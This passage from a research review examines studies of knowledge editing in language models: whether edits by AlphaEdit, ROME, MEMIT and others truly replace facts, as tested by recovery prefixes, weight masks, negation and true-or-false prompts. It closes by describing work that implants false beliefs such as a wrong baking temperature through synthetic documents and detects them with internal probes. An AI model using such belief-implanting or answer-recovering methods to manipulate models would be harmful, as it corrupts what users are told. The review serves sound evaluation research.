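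On the edit questions, RLEdit made the new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old one on average (a log margin of 8.17), yet the model answered with it less than half the time. Comparing the two probabilities would therefore have missed the problem. The margin is not adjusted for length, so it may be inflated where the old answer was a long sentence.

Multiple-choice tests have their own biases. Small models can be sensitive to the order of the options, but when Gu and colleagues swapped the two answers for the unedited model, the result changed by at most 2.3 points. Other parts of the setup mattered more. Across three prompt templates, the unedited model chose the gold target about 40% of the time without the "uncertain" option and about 50% with it. It is odd that adding an option made the model choose the target more often, and neither figure matches the 33.7% in the main results.

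This uncertainty is too small to explain AlphaEdit's lead, but it could explain the differences between RLEdit, UltraEdit and the unedited model. Gu and colleagues write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fall below the unedited model, although their table puts both above it. The safest conclusion is that neither editor clearly changed the model's choices.

The published results do not include the order check for edited models. The published prompt lists the old answer as A and the target as B, so an edit that made the model favour the letter B would look like a success. Repeating the test with the answers swapped would take about a minute of computing.

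The "old answer" is also sometimes only a guess. Gu and colleagues kept a fact if the model repeated its answer after reading a supporting passage it had written itself. In one of their examples, the unedited model was asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. It answered "Aubert" and wrote a passage describing 14 Irene as a radioactive isotope. An edit doesn't have to displace any real knowledge here, and the unedited model might well recognise the right name when it sees it. This could be why the unedited model rejected its own answer in a third of cases.

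### Adding a passage to the prompt

Gu and colleagues repeated the test with short passages in the prompt. The table gives the share of cases in which the model chose the new answer:

| Editor | No passage | Passage supports old answer | Passage supports new answer | Passage supports a third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7% | 14.0% | 88.5% | 31.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 5.9% | 93.5% | 53.6% |
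| RLEdit | 41.9% | 15.9% | 89.1% | 36.6% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 14.5% | 88.9% | 30.1% |

AlphaEdit's success drops to almost zero when the prompt includes a passage supporting the old answer. The unedited model changes its original answers just as readily when a passage supports the new ones. The prompt also tells the model to use "the given information" together with its own knowledge, so a model that follows the passage is following instructions. Gu and colleagues conclude that edited knowledge is fragile, but these results show that a passage can override what is in the weights, edited or not.

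In one comparison, editing appears to have had a side effect. Given a passage supporting the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new answer 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model, although the edit should have made the new answer more likely.

Even an irrelevant passage lowered the unedited model's rate from 33.7% to 17.6% and UltraEdit's from 37.3% to 20.0%. Much of UltraEdit's fall to 14.5% may therefore come from having any passage in the prompt.

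When the passage supported a third answer, the options did not include it, and models chose "uncertain" much more often. Gu and colleagues call this "cognitive deadlock", but it could equally be a sensible response to a passage that contradicts both choices.

They also edited the same facts twice more, first to a false answer and then back to the original target. AlphaEdit's rate was 56.8% after this third round, compared with 79.4% after the first. They attribute the drop to residues of the conflicting edits. But the model had received 3,000 edits by then, and long sequences of edits also damage a model even when the edits don't conflict. A control run with unrelated edits in the second round would separate the two causes.

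### Prompts that bring the old answer back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, looked for text that makes an edited model return to its old answer. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but the old answer when such text comes first. They tried three kinds of prefix:

- A summary of the old answer's Wikipedia article, up to three sentences long. For an edit that moved a television network's headquarters from Toronto to London, the prefix described Toronto.
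- The old answer repeated several times, such as "Apple" ten times before "Tim Cook is employed by".
- A question containing the old answer, such as "Was Internet Explorer 10 created by Microsoft?"

The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the old answer on the CounterFact prompts:

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |
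| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| MEND | 35.2% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

Xie and colleagues first edited models with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and calculated these percentages only on the prompts that brought the old answer back after at least one of the three methods. They do not report how many prompts they discarded. AlphaEdit's 72.5% is therefore its failure rate on prompts already known to be difficult, not on all edits. AlphaEdit was not used to select the prompts, so the selection did not directly cause its high rate.

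Inside the model, Xie and colleagues found that the prefix weakened the new answer's signal in the earlier layers, at the last token of the subject, but the old answer still ranked below the new one there. In later layers, particular attention heads (the separate units within an attention block) added the old answer at the last position of the prompt. Switching off the most prominent heads in the model edited with ROME lowered the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%, but raised the new answer's only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so these heads explain part of the effect.

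The objection that a contradicting passage may rightly change an answer hardly applies here, because a description of Toronto contains no information about where the network has its headquarters, and repeating "Apple" is not a claim about Tim Cook.

Copying is a more serious rival explanation, since all three prefixes contain or describe the old answer. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that language models give higher probabilities to tokens that have appeared in the prompt, even when those tokens are random. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this tendency for a token $w$, context $c$ and question $q$ as

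$$\Delta = \log P(w \mid c, q) - \log P(w \mid q)$$

and states the hypothesis that $\Delta$ is positive on average for every token in the context. An edited model could thus write "Apple" because it has just read the word ten times, without retrieving anything about Tim Cook. The attention heads do not rule this out, because a head that copies from the prompt would also add the old answer at the last position.

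A simple control would repeat a third company's name before the same sentence. If the edited model named that company as often as it returned to Apple, copying alone could explain the result. Copying would still be a practical weakness, since real prompts often mention outdated answers, but it would not show that the old fact remained in the model.

### Recovering the old answer without naming it

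Copying cannot explain recoveries in which the prompt never mentions the old answer. Baser and colleagues trained their 16-vector recovery prefix on 1,000 edited CounterFact facts and tested it on 1,000 others. With the prefix, the edited model's top prediction matched the unedited model's on 80.07% of the test facts, averaged over three models and five editors. A prefix of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type, recovered 49.0%.

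The prefix may have learned to favour common answers, such as widely spoken languages for questions about someone's mother tongue. It also improved recall in unedited models, so its effect is not specific to edits. Neither seems enough to explain an 80% match on facts the prefix was not trained on. The unedited model's answers must still have been largely recoverable from the edited weights.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, reached a similar result by changing the weights. They trained a single mask that sets between 4.5% and 15.3% of the edited layer's weights to zero, depending on the model and editor. On unseen ROME and MEMIT edits, the masked model gave the old answer a higher probability than the new one in 68% to 82% of cases, compared with at most 7.2% before masking. The same mask worked for many different facts, so it could not have stored their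 individual answers. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these editors suppress old knowledge instead of overwriting it.

AlphaEdit did well on the multiple-choice test, but in Baser and colleagues' study, the prefix recovered 80% of the predictions that AlphaEdit had changed in GPT-2 XL. The results are not directly comparable because the models and datasets differ. Still, choosing the new answer over the old one is poor evidence that the old one is gone.

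### Negated questions

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the word "not" in a prompt changes an edited model's answer. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also did the reverse, training the edit on the negated sentence and testing the ordinary one.

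The study covers nine editors of the same family as MEMIT, with 2,000 edits per dataset. The table shows how often AlphaEdit's version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the edit target. High scores are correct in the first two columns of results and wrong in the last two:

| Dataset | Edit "is", test "is" | Edit "is not", test "is not" | Edit "is", test "is not" | Edit "is not", test "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
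| CounterFact | 95.6% | 96.0% | 73.1% | 83.0% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 93.6% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 89.8% | 53.4% | 73.2% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 64.2% | 4.2% | 36.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that editing creates a shortcut from the subject to the target that ignores the words between them. They write that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets, but Wiki-Counterfact is a clear exception when the edit is positive and the test is negative. In that setting, no editor produced the target more than 8.2% of the time on Llama or 14.8% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the paper does not explain why.

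It also lacks a baseline for unedited models, which often ignore negation too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added a negation to questions that eight unedited models had answered correctly. The models repeated the same answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for instance by naming Madrid as a city that is not the capital of Spain. On the two datasets of simple facts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct repeated its answer 57% and 87% of the time. Models did this more often when they were more confident of the original answer, and editing tends to produce very confident answers. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) traces such errors in unedited models to attention heads that promote the usual answer regardless of the negation.

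AlphaEdit's 73.1% and 87.5% are therefore close to the rates for a similar unedited model on facts it learned in training. The comparison is rough because the prompts and model versions differ, but it makes the result much weaker evidence that edited facts are less genuine than ordinary ones. If models fail to understand "not" in the same way with both kinds of fact, that failure cannot show a difference between them.

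CounterFact's false targets create another problem. Darrieux's mother tongue really is not English, so a model that kept its original knowledge could also complete the negated sentence with "English".

The reversed test is stronger evidence. The test sentence contains no negation, so a general weakness with "not" cannot explain why a model trained on "is not English" goes on to say that Darrieux's mother tongue is English. The way these editors work explains it. Their key comes from the subject's last token, "Darrieux", which later words cannot affect, so the key is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The training loss makes "English" more likely after "is not", and nothing in it makes "English" less likely after "is". This supports Liu and colleagues' account of a direct link from subject to target, at least for editors that write at the subject's position. Liu and colleagues did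 not test fine-tuning methods such as LocFT-BF.

In a second test, Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. For AlphaEdit on CounterFact, Llama accepted the new fact in 76.5% of cases and Qwen2.5 in only 31.2%, although their scores for producing the target were 95.6% and 86.0%. The scoring is somewhat biased against the editing methods, because it dropped facts that the model called true both before and after the edit but kept those that changed from true to false. Even so, the difference between the two models shows that a model's ability to produce an answer can be a weak predictor of whether it will endorse that answer.

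### Whether these tests measure belief

Gu and colleagues write that editors leave a model's "internal beliefs" in place, but their evidence is the letter the model chose. The negation and true-or-false tests also depend on outputs. Outputs are suitable evidence for claims about behaviour, such as how the model answers a question or responds in other contexts. They are weaker evidence for claims about what the model still holds, since a model can choose the wrong letter for reasons unrelated to the fact.

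*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used behavioural tests and measurements inside the model to study false claims implanted in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, estimate bakery costs and defend the claim against a second model. AlphaEdit did poorly on these tests. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true often succeeded, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. The comparison disadvantages AlphaEdit, which is designed for short facts and had to implant each detailed story as a series of single-sentence edits.

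Slocum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors for true and false statements. These classifiers labeled most of the claims implanted through documents as true. A stricter set, trained on a smaller model to tell implanted falsehoods from true statements, detected most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the classifiers may have picked up traces of that style.
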